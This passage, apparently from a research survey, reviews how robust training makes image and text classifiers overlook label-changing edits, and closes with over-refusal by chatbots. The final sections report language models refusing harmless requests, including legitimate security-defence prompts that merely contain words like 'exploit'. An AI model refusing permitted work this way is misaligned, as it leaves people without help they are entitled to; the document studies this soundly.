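*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a certified defence that combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds during training. (This is a different group from the one that developed TRADES.) The large MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP had a standard accuracy of 97% to 98% and a certified accuracy of 87% to 88% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

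Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these networks on all 100 automatic edits at 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answers. The network's predictions matched the original MNIST labels on 96% of the images, but matched people's labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits edited by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time.

The researchers call the 12% no better than chance, but it is more informative to compare it with the result for a classifier that recognises every original digit and never changes its prediction after an edit. That classifier would agree with people only on the edits where they keep their original answer.

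| Edits at 0.4 | People changed their answer | Agreement if the prediction never changes | Certified classifier's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% | 12% |

The certified classifier gets exactly the score this hypothetical classifier would. The drop from 63% to 12% is therefore due to how often people changed their answers, not because the hand-made edits were harder for it to classify.

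The reported figures also imply that the classifier recognised at most two of the 37 automatic label changes, whereas the undefended network recognised 19. The classifier's prediction differed from the original label on only four images. Each match with a new label added one to the number of images on which it agreed with people. For that total to stay at 63, it must have wrongly departed from the original label equally often on images that people read as unchanged. If the correct total is 60, it recognised none of the changes.

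All of this is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that the prediction stays the same even when an edit changes the digit.

For at least 87% of test digits, the classifier's prediction is correct and no edit within 0.4 can change it. Editing by hand changed people's answers for 88% of a random sample. At those rates, the two groups share at least 75% of the digits, so for about three quarters of the test set an attacker could make an edit that the classifier is certain to get wrong. Its accuracy against an attacker who may also change the true label would be at most about 25%. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, so this limit could easily be off by ten points, but it would still be far below 87%.

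### Adding rotations and shifts to training

Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training to discourage classifiers from relying on features that people ignore. They sampled ten random versions of each training image, attacked each version with 40 steps of PGD, and trained on the most damaging result. Networks with a perturbation budget of 0.25 or more trained successfully only if the budget increased gradually, so the researchers started at 0.2 and raised it by 0.05 every five passes through the data.

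Robust accuracy against the combined attack fell as the budget grew, which was a useful warning that the budget was becoming too large. By contrast, a network trained without rotations and shifts still scored 90% under PGD at a budget of 0.4. This is probably because a rotated and shifted digit can come much closer to a digit of another class.

The networks trained with rotations and shifts also agreed with people more often on the successful edits at 0.4, but the ones trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network. The test may have favoured training with rotations and shifts, because the automatic edits came from rotated and shifted digits.

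### Training on label-changing edits

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, instead added label-changing edits to the training data. They trained two versions of the small network designed by Mądry and colleagues, one in the ordinary way and one with PGD at a budget of 0.3. They then retrained both on 500 digits they had edited with the automatic method of Tramèr and colleagues.

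They compared two ways of labelling these digits. One kept the original image's label, which they call the algorithm's label. The other used the most common answer from ten people. They also tried training on both kinds of adversarial example at once, by adding the 500 edited digits, with people's labels, to each round of PGD training.

They measured robust accuracy on 100 PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, and they measured agreement with people on 100 hand-made edits that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

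| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement on hand-made edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then edits with old labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD, then edits with old labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then edits with people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then edits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
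| Ordinary, then PGD and edits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows support the 2020 findings. The two networks have the same design, and adversarial training lowered agreement with people by 22 points. The effect may be larger on edits that change the label. In the 2020 study, about three quarters of the hand-made edits at 0.3 left people's answers unchanged. If the 100 test images include such edits, a network gets credit for keeping its prediction on them.

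Rauter and colleagues argue that the automatic method doesn't determine labels correctly, and the poor results with old labels show that nobody should train on them. This doesn't undermine the earlier human study, because Tramèr and colleagues took their labels from people and reported that many automatic edits had failed. Wrong labels alone can't easily explain why the ordinary network's standard accuracy fell to 7.9%, which is below chance. If the method failed as often as in the 2020 study, many of the old labels were still right. The retraining procedure may have caused part of the collapse.

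When the PGD-trained network continued training on label-changing edits alone, it gained nine points of agreement with people but lost almost 37 points of robust accuracy. The network trained on PGD examples and edits together scored higher on both measures than the sequentially trained one, probably because it never stopped seeing PGD examples. Its standard accuracy was three points lower.

Combined training didn't remove the conflict. The PGD-trained network was still almost ten points more robust than the combined network, and the ordinary network agreed with people nine points more often. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the combined network has the highest average score when label-changing edits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. But a real attacker could choose whichever kind of attack works best, in which case the lower of a network's two scores matters more. That score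 is 71.0% for the combined network, 57.9% for the PGD-trained one and 0% for the ordinary one, so combined training has a clearer advantage by this standard.

These figures are uncertain because each test of robustness and agreement used only 100 images, so the difference between 67.0% and 71.0% agreement is about four images. The ordinary network's standard accuracy of 99.9% is also unusually high for MNIST, where other studies report about 99.5%. The results fluctuated during training, and stopping after 923 rounds would have given 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement. But if the researchers chose that round by looking at the test results, those figures probably overstate performance on new images.

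Rauter and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more edits, other datasets and larger networks. Their study seems to be the closest thing to an independent replication on digits, but it reuses the 2020 study's editing method and test images. They had new people label 500 edits but don't report how often those people changed their answers, so the original success rates are still based on 40 evaluators and a few hundred edited images.

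### Large budgets in later benchmarks

Researchers continued to compare certified defences at large MNIST budgets after these results. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, reports a best certified accuracy of 93.95% at a budget of 0.3. In the 2020 study, hand edits within that budget changed people's answers for 26% of the sampled digits. If that share holds for the whole test set, a network with this certified accuracy must misclassify an edited version of at least about 20% of the digits.

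At a budget of 0.1, the strongest networks in *CTBENCH* have a certified accuracy of about 98.5%, and one reaches 99.18% standard accuracy, close to the 99.50% of ordinary training. The certificate itself should rarely force errors at that budget. But the 2020 training experiments suggest that these networks could still miss label changes caused by larger edits, which certified accuracy at 0.1 doesn't measure.

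The problem has also had little effect on how researchers compare methods. For example, the 2026 evaluation by Kaulen and colleagues compares certified networks only by their standard and certified accuracy.

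## Does the same failure appear with natural images?

Small edits can change what people see in a photograph, and on CIFAR-10 some of these edits stay within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust digit classifiers often keep the old label after an edit that changes which digit people see. It is much less clear whether robust photograph classifiers make the same mistake, because the available studies didn't measure it directly.

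In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the conflict they had found on digits would appear in other image tasks once researchers could train strongly robust networks for them. They knew from earlier experiments that large perturbations can change what people see. A change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 32/255 were already too invariant. But all of these changes are at least twice the usual limit.

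### A predicted limit on robust accuracy

By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it, also estimated how much further larger networks and more data could raise this figure. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on the test images. For perfectly realistic training images, it is

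L(N, D) = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. A second fit, a straight line, converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. With images as realistic as those from one of the best generators in the study, the constant rises to 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%.

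Getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 700 million times as many as their best network needed. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Under the fitted formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

The formula worked well within the range of the experiments. It indicated that the previous best network was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, had a robust accuracy almost one point higher.

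The limit itself is less certain because no network in the study scored much above 75%, so the prediction extends the trend by about 15 points. A different formula fitted to the same experiments has a constant of 0.52, which gives a limit of about 87%. Every network was also a WideResNet trained with TRADES, so the constant may partly reflect that design and training method.

### Attacked images that people misread

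Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that another cause was attacks that changed the true label. They examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. All three people were on the research team.

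The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four judges chose its original class, or if one judge did with high confidence, and invalid otherwise. An invalid image was deceptive if the network and most of the judges made the same wrong choice, and ambiguous if it showed no clear object.

| Result under attack | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The network was correct | 7,371 | 73.7% |
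| The network was wrong, valid image | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| The network was wrong, deceptive image | about 284 | 2.8% |
| The network was wrong, ambiguous image | about 443 | 4.4% |

Of the 727 invalid images, 39% were deceptive. In these, the attack had added features of animals such as birds, deer or dogs that weren't in the original pictures. The judges took as long as they liked, so brief viewing can't explain their mistakes.

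On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 right, which gives an overall accuracy of 90.46%. Because this is close to the predicted limit of 90%, they saw it as support for both estimates.

The match is weak evidence that changed labels explain the limit, because the people also misread some of the unaltered pictures. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, they would have made about 300 of their roughly 950 mistakes without any attack. The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

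The count of invalid images is also imprecise, because it relies on only three people, who knew the purpose of the study. Attacking another network would have produced different images. An ordinary network would probably yield very few invalid ones, because an attack can fool it without changing anything that people notice. GPT-4 chose the original class for 44% of the attacked images, but this doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack on itself.

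### When the benchmark rewards the wrong answer

On the deceptive images, the network gave the same answer as most people, but the benchmark counted that answer as wrong. A network that kept the original label despite the visible change would have scored better.

A network that gave the original label for every attacked image in this study would score 100% but contradict most of the human judges on about 284 images. This score is possible in principle, because CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible therefore can't apply to the benchmark score. A future network might exceed the predicted 90% partly by ignoring changes that people see.

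Adversarial training can reward the same mistake with natural images. In one example, the ten-step attack used during training altered an image of a horse so that people could see it as either a horse or a dog, but training still used the label "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues call this result preliminary and don't estimate how many training images are affected.

They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Excluding all 727 raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, they checked only the images that the network got wrong, so the correction could only raise its score. Each network would also need its own check, because the attack would produce different images for each one.

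The study also couldn't find errors like those on digits, where networks kept the old label, because the judges saw only images on which the network's answer differed from the original label. If the network ignored label-changing edits to any of the other 7,371 images, the study counted those errors as correct answers.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv and colleagues provide stronger evidence that perturbations made with robust networks affect people, because they tested participants recruited online instead of relying on their own judgment of the images. In their ImageNet experiments, perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 30 usually changed people's answers, often to a target category chosen in advance.

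Changing the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, with the same ℓ2 budget, didn't make people choose that category more often. The effect therefore depends on which pixels change and how, as well as on the size of the change.

The choice of starting picture mattered less. People chose the target category about 60% of the time with the original starting pictures, 51% with pictures of the same kinds of animal from another source, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70% with random noise.

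The network that guides the perturbation must have some robustness, but more isn't always better. Perturbations guided by a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 changed people's answers more effectively than those guided by one trained with a budget of 10. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations from networks without robust training did fool people, but only when they had little time to look.

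Perturbations can also make pictures easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that people recognised pictures more accurately after the pictures were changed to raise a robust network's score for the correct class, and that the improvement grew with the ℓ2 budget. Robust networks seem to respond to many of the features that people use, since strengthening those features helps people and weakening them causes mistakes.

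These experiments don't show that labels change within the usual ImageNet budgets. Under the common ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a perturbation to a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1, about a fifth of the largest that Gaziv and colleagues tested. The evidence for label changes at a standard benchmark budget comes from CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny and less clear even before they are perturbed.

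### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

If some perturbations within a budget change the true label and others don't, training could treat the two kinds differently. Addepalli and colleagues tried this in 2022 with Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which they designed for CIFAR-10 perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual budget.

At this budget, gradient attacks on a robust network can change an image's true label, while attacks on an ordinary network and gradient-free attacks such as Square usually don't. Addepalli and colleagues explain this difference between the networks using the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. An attack on the ordinary classifier changes the many weak features, while an attack on the robust one has to change the strong feature that determines the label.

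Contrast also mattered in the paper's examples. Low-contrast pictures changed label at smaller perturbation budgets, while high-contrast ones kept their label even under large perturbations. This is plausible, since a smaller change can erase or redraw a faint outline.

Asking people to label every perturbation during training would be far too slow, so the method uses the type of attack as a substitute.

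1. For the first quarter of training, the budget is 4/255. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. Until it reaches 12/255, training is close to ordinary TRADES. The network learns to make the same prediction on the attacked picture as on the original.
3. In the last quarter, training alternates between two kinds of attack. The first tries to change the prediction while keeping the picture similar to the original, as measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS. The network still has to match its prediction on the original.
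4. The second kind is an ordinary gradient attack on the network, which may change the label. The network has to match a mixture of its predictions on the original and on a more strongly attacked copy.

For example, suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the original picture and 20% on the strongly attacked copy, and "deer" gets the rest. If the original has a weight of 0.75 in the mixture, the target for "frog" is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20%, or 72.5%. This target lets the network become less certain as the frog begins to look like a deer.

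The table compares this method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which was among the strongest methods without extra training images at the time. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The combined score against Square and Ray-S is the more meaningful one at 16/255, because neither attack uses gradients and both mostly leave the true label unchanged.

| Dataset and network | Method | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and Ray-S, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
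|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Oracle-Aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Oracle-Aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% | 11.04% |
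| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Oracle-Aligned | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% | 12.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method improves robustness at both budgets with almost no change in standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it also raises standard accuracy by three points. Training takes about as long as with AWP.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without the LPIPS term or the mixed targets, the parts of their method that give label-changing attacks special treatment. Standard accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, but accuracy under GAMA, a gradient attack, rose from 22.73% to 24.93% at 16/255. If some of those attacks change the true label, part of this apparent gain in robustness comes from images to which the model still gives the original label, even though it is now wrong.

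The results don't show that the new method agrees with people more often after a label change. Addepalli and colleagues judged which attacks change labels by looking at examples, and they report no human labels for the attacked test pictures. The method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast pictures, which suggests that the method mainly improves robustness to perturbations that preserve the label.

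The method also uses the network's own output as part of the training target. If the network still classifies an image as a frog after it has been changed into a deer, the mixed target will still be mostly "frog". Training up to 12/255 also assumes that those perturbations leave the label unchanged, but Bartoldson and colleagues later found label changes at 8/255. But their deceptive images came from a much more robust network, so attacks on the smaller networks of 2022 may have produced fewer.

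### What robust networks ignore

Recent studies have examined invariance in robust networks without requiring the edits to be small. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but produce a similar score for the same class.

The researchers started with a reference picture for a class such as "cup". An image generator produced many candidates, and a search algorithm favoured those that differed most from the reference while keeping the network's score for "cup" about the same. They ran separate searches, measuring the difference in pixels, in a middle layer of the network or in a deep layer. The pixel searches mostly changed brightness and contrast, the middle-layer searches changed texture and colour, and the deep-layer searches changed things like the viewpoint or the number of objects.

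Twenty-five people then tried to identify the pictures by choosing one of 12 categories. If people still see a cup, the network has ignored a change that doesn't matter for the task, but if they don't, it may be too invariant. In all three kinds of search, people recognised the pictures made with a robust ResNet-50 significantly more often than those made with an ordinary one, so in this test robust training brought the network's invariances closer to people's.

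However, the robust network's advantage was smaller for deep-layer searches. People found its pictures from these searches harder to recognise than those from the pixel searches, but the opposite was true for the ordinary network. The robust network's score for a class can apparently stay high even when complex features that people need to recognise that class are changed.

This pattern may depend on the training norm. The human experiment used a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. When Tausani and colleagues used a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget, the deep-layer pictures were at least as recognisable as the others. They tested that result only with other robust networks as observers, so it may not hold for people.

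These searches moved very far from the reference pictures. In a separate test on 77 classes, the pixel searches reached an average ℓ2 distance of 271, about nine times the largest perturbation that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people. A network could do well on such pictures and still miss a small edit that replaces one object with another. The results also don't distinguish pictures that look like another class from pictures that people can't recognise.

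Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mix of improvement and remaining error in 2026. For a CIFAR-10 network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the pictures it confidently assigned to each class varied in about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, and the samples were unrecognisable. A few samples were recognisable for a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, and these came from classes whose pictures varied in only 80 to 140 dimensions.

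Even the most robust networks therefore give confident answers for many pictures with no recognisable object, which is a serious form of excessive invariance. It differs from the form that Tramèr and colleagues found on digits, because their definition requires people to see another class.

Balasubramanian and colleagues did find that form in 2023, although their edits had no size limit. After turning a picture of one class into near-copies of pictures from other classes without changing the network's answer, they mixed the original with two of these near-copies in different proportions. Robust networks stayed highly confident in the original class over a large share of the possible mixtures, at distances well beyond the perturbation limit used in training. Together with the newer studies, this suggests that robust networks' answers match people's more closely on average but still stay the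 same despite obvious changes across large regions of image space.

### How often do robust networks keep the old label?

The 2024 human study found that a perturbation of 8/255 can change the label of a CIFAR-10 picture. To measure how often robust networks miss such changes, researchers would need pictures that weren't chosen because they fool the network being tested. They could take deceptive images made with one robust network and count how often other robust networks still give the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their attacked images but didn't report how often it still gave the original label for the deceptive ones.

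The closest evidence on ImageNet comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who found that a robust network changed its answers at about half the perturbation size that people needed to change theirs. The network was still too sensitive to these edits, so keeping the old label was probably not its main problem.

That comparison may make excessive invariance look rarer than it is, because the perturbations came from another network with the same design and training budget. A perturbation designed to change one network's answer is likely to use features that the other also responds to, so it would seldom reveal a change that people notice and both networks ignore. On digits, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by making edits without using the classifiers under test and asking people to confirm the new labels. None of these studies on photographs does the same within a standard budget.

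## Does the same failure appear with text and language models?

Text classifiers can make the same mistake as digit classifiers. In experiments from 2022, training them to give the same answer when words were replaced with synonyms made them more likely to overlook a word that reversed a sentence's meaning. The evidence on chatbots is less direct. Many defences against malicious prompts make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests. However, recent comparisons of the same model with and without a defence cover filters, added instructions and steering, not robustness training.

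Text has no equivalent of a pixel norm. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Counting the replaced words gives a rough distance, but replacing a single word can change the meaning a great deal or hardly at all. For example, the questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" mean the same thing. They still do if "digital" in the first question is replaced with "digitized", but replacing "difference" with "sameness" reverses that question's meaning.

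In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tried both edits on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained to recognise duplicate questions. BERT wrongly changed its answer to "not duplicate" after the first edit, with 92.3% confidence, and wrongly kept the answer "duplicate" after the second, with 97.6% confidence. They call sensitivity-based adversarial examples like the first "fickle" and invariance-based ones like the second "obstinate".

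### Synonym and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues used two tasks in which a classifier compares two sentences. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

To create a fickle example, the attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five permitted versions, including the original, the attacker can choose from almost ten million sentences. The attack starts with the words that influence the prediction most, and it succeeds if the prediction changes.

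To create an obstinate example, the attacker may change only one word and must replace it with an antonym from the dictionary database WordNet. The attack succeeds if the model's prediction stays the same. The researchers left out sentence pairs where an antonym was unlikely to change the label, such as pairs of non-duplicate questions.

A synonym attack can replace every word in a text without changing its label, but an antonym attack can change the label by replacing just one. A budget on the number of replaced words therefore has the same problem as the ℓ2 budget for the goldfinch photograph, because any budget large enough to allow the harmless edits also allows the label-changing one.

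Neither kind of edit always has the intended effect. "Competition" is a synonym of "race", but not in a sentence about the human race. And if a sentence mentions great weather and then suggests going out to have fun, the speaker is still suggesting outdoor activities after "great" is changed to "bad". Earlier human studies found that synonym attacks mostly preserve the label. Chen and colleagues report that antonyms changed the meaning most of the time, but give no figure.

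### How robust training changed each error rate

Chen and colleagues tested two existing defences, A2T and SAFER. A2T is adversarial training with synonym attacks. SAFER is a certified method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training, much as randomised smoothing adds noise to images. The table shows results for BERT with each defence and with the researchers' own method, balanced adversarial training.

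| Task | Training | Standard accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Inference | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Inference | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Inference | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Paraphrase | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Paraphrase | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
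| Paraphrase | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Paraphrase | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made antonym attacks five to six points more successful. With RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, the increase was 11 points on inference and almost six on paraphrases. Antonym attacks also became more successful on two other datasets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both defences make a model more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but their results support this only for SAFER. A2T changed the success rate of antonym attacks by less than two points in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by almost nine in the fourth. This may be because A2T provides less robustness than SAFER. On digits, networks trained with larger budgets likewise missed more label changes. Similarly, when the researchers trained SAFER on smaller batches,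 synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often.

Obstinate errors increased while standard accuracy barely fell. SAFER's largest drop in accuracy was 1.6 points, for RoBERTa on inference, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

The way SAFER finds synonyms may be partly responsible. It treats words as synonyms if they have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers based on the contexts in which words appear. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear in similar contexts, so SAFER may treat some of them as synonyms. Training would then teach the classifier to ignore differences that change the label, as it does with images when the budget is too large.

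The antonym success rates are hard to interpret, though. The attack searches for an antonym that leaves the prediction unchanged, so it may favour replacements that don't change the correct answer, like the one about the weather. A classifier that keeps its answer in such a case is right, but the attack still counts as successful. Some of the increase under SAFER could therefore come from correct answers, and measuring how much would require human labels. A separate test added or removed negations such as "not". SAFER made these attacks more successful on paraphrases but had no significant effect on inference.

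### Balanced adversarial training

Balanced adversarial training teaches the classifier to respond differently to synonyms and antonyms. It uses contrastive learning, which moves the internal representations of similar examples closer together and those of dissimilar examples further apart. For each training sentence, the method makes one version with synonyms and another with an antonym. The more successful of its two variants adds this term to the ordinary loss:

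max(0, d(original, synonym version) + m − d(original, antonym version))

Here d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and m is a margin, which worked best at 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is at 0.3, the term is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the term falls to 0.3. It reaches zero only when the synonym version has the same representation as the original and the antonym version is at the maximum distance of 1.

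Compared with ordinary training, this method lowered the success rate of antonym attacks by 23 to 29 percentage points and of synonym attacks by 2 to 11, while standard accuracy changed by less than a point. But synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often against this method as against SAFER, the best defence against such attacks.

The improvement on antonyms may be smaller than it looks because the training and the attack use the same kind of replacement. The classifier may partly have learned to change its answer whenever a word is replaced with its antonym. A classifier that always did so would have a perfect score against this attack but would misclassify the weather sentence.

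### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

Edits written by people are a better test of whether a classifier follows changes in meaning. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually to change the correct answer. They didn't consult a model while editing, so the edits don't target any particular model's weaknesses. A contrast set consists of one original example and its edited versions. The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right.

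BERT classified 93.8% of the original IMDb film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, with a consistency of 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to understand.

A grammar test produced a clearer case of excessive invariance. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser, a program that works out sentence structure, got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Choosing at random between the two readings would give 25%. The parser seems to favor one reading for each combination of words and to ignore the part of the sentence that determines which reading is correct. It had no robustness training, so this kind of error can also come from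 ordinary training.

Counterfactually augmented data uses similar edits for training as well as testing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one editor changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the edited ones, about the same as guessing. BERT did much better, getting 87.4% of the original reviews and 82.2% of the edited ones right.

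BERT did worse on inference. After training on 500,000 original sentence pairs, its accuracy was 90.4% on ordinary test pairs but 54.3% on pairs in which people had rewritten the first sentence to change the label.

Kaushik and colleagues then compared two training sets of 8,300 pairs. Including edited pairs raised accuracy on the rewritten sentences from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered standard accuracy from 77.8% to 73.5%. Learning to respond to label-changing edits can therefore also lower standard accuracy. This is probably because the edits break associations that predict the label in the original dataset but are irrelevant to the task, much like overly robust features in images.

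### What newer models score

Later models almost closed the gap on film reviews. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested 19 models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The best model on the edited reviews from the contrast sets scored 95.7%, 0.3 points below its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Gaps of nine to ten points remained on the counterfactual inference pairs and on a contrast set of yes-or-no questions. They also tested Flan-T5-11B, which answered from instructions and a few examples. Its consistency was still below its accuracy on the original questions, and asking it to explain its reasoning hardly helped.

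*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports results for OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 on CondaQA, a reading test about negation. In one example, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except his guitar and his car. An edit to the passage adds the guitar to the losses, which changes the answer to the question of whether he could still play it.

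| Measure | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage correct | 91.9% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| Consistent after a paraphrase | 93.6% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Consistent after a change in the negation's scope | 86.5% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistent after removing the negation | 88.2% | 56.9% | 67.3% |
| All four passages correct | 81.6% | 45.9% | 48.5% |

After edits to the negation, o3-mini's consistency is 13 to 14 points lower than after paraphrases, compared with 5 to 7 points lower for people. The model therefore seems to handle changes in wording better than changes in meaning. The gap between its accuracy on single passages and how often it gets all four right is less informative, because four passages give a model more chances to make a mistake. If o3-mini's errors were independent and equally common on every passage, it would get all four right about 27% of the time.

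Progress has been slower on DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage. The model that Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020 had a consistency of 39.0%, and o3-mini reached 53.5%, although the two studies may have scored answers slightly differently. This version of o3-mini is from January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so these gaps may now be much smaller.

The results also depend on whether people or a model wrote the edits. When Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the questions and edits, most models scored higher than on the human-written ones. GPT-4o, for example, answered all four CondaQA passages correctly in 47.7% of the generated sets and 37.2% of the human-written ones. Automatically generated tests may therefore underestimate how often models miss a change in meaning.

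### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbot developers want a model to refuse a harmful request however someone words it. Making a model do this commonly causes it to refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. Suppose a model correctly refuses to explain how to kill a person. If it still refuses when someone changes "person" to "frozen computer program", it has made the same kind of error as a classifier that misses a label-changing edit.

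The same refusal can also be a sensitivity error. If the model explains how to stop a frozen program but refuses when "kill" replaces "stop", it has reacted to a change that doesn't matter. Researchers can distinguish these errors by comparing the model's responses to pairs of prompts, but not from its refusal rate on harmless prompts alone.

Pairs of harmful and safe requests also help identify a model that refuses everything. Such a model resists every attack, just as a classifier that always answers "3" has a certificate of unlimited radius. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken requests, uses such pairs and introduces a balanced refusal rate. The rate is based on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on two groups. A model that refuses everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it scores 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the safe ones.

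The comparison with image classifiers has limits. People can usually agree that a picture shows a horse, but whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. A malicious prompt also needn't be a small edit of a harmless one, so there is no natural perturbation budget. A filter can also refuse more harmless prompts because its threshold is stricter, even if its sensitivity to edits hasn't changed.

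*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations with language models from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing alarming terms such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of prompts with the same meaning but without such terms. This is a sensitivity error, because the wording changed the response when the purpose was the same. The study compares different models, not one model with and without a defence, so it doesn't measure the side effects of any particular defence.

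### The same model with and without a defence

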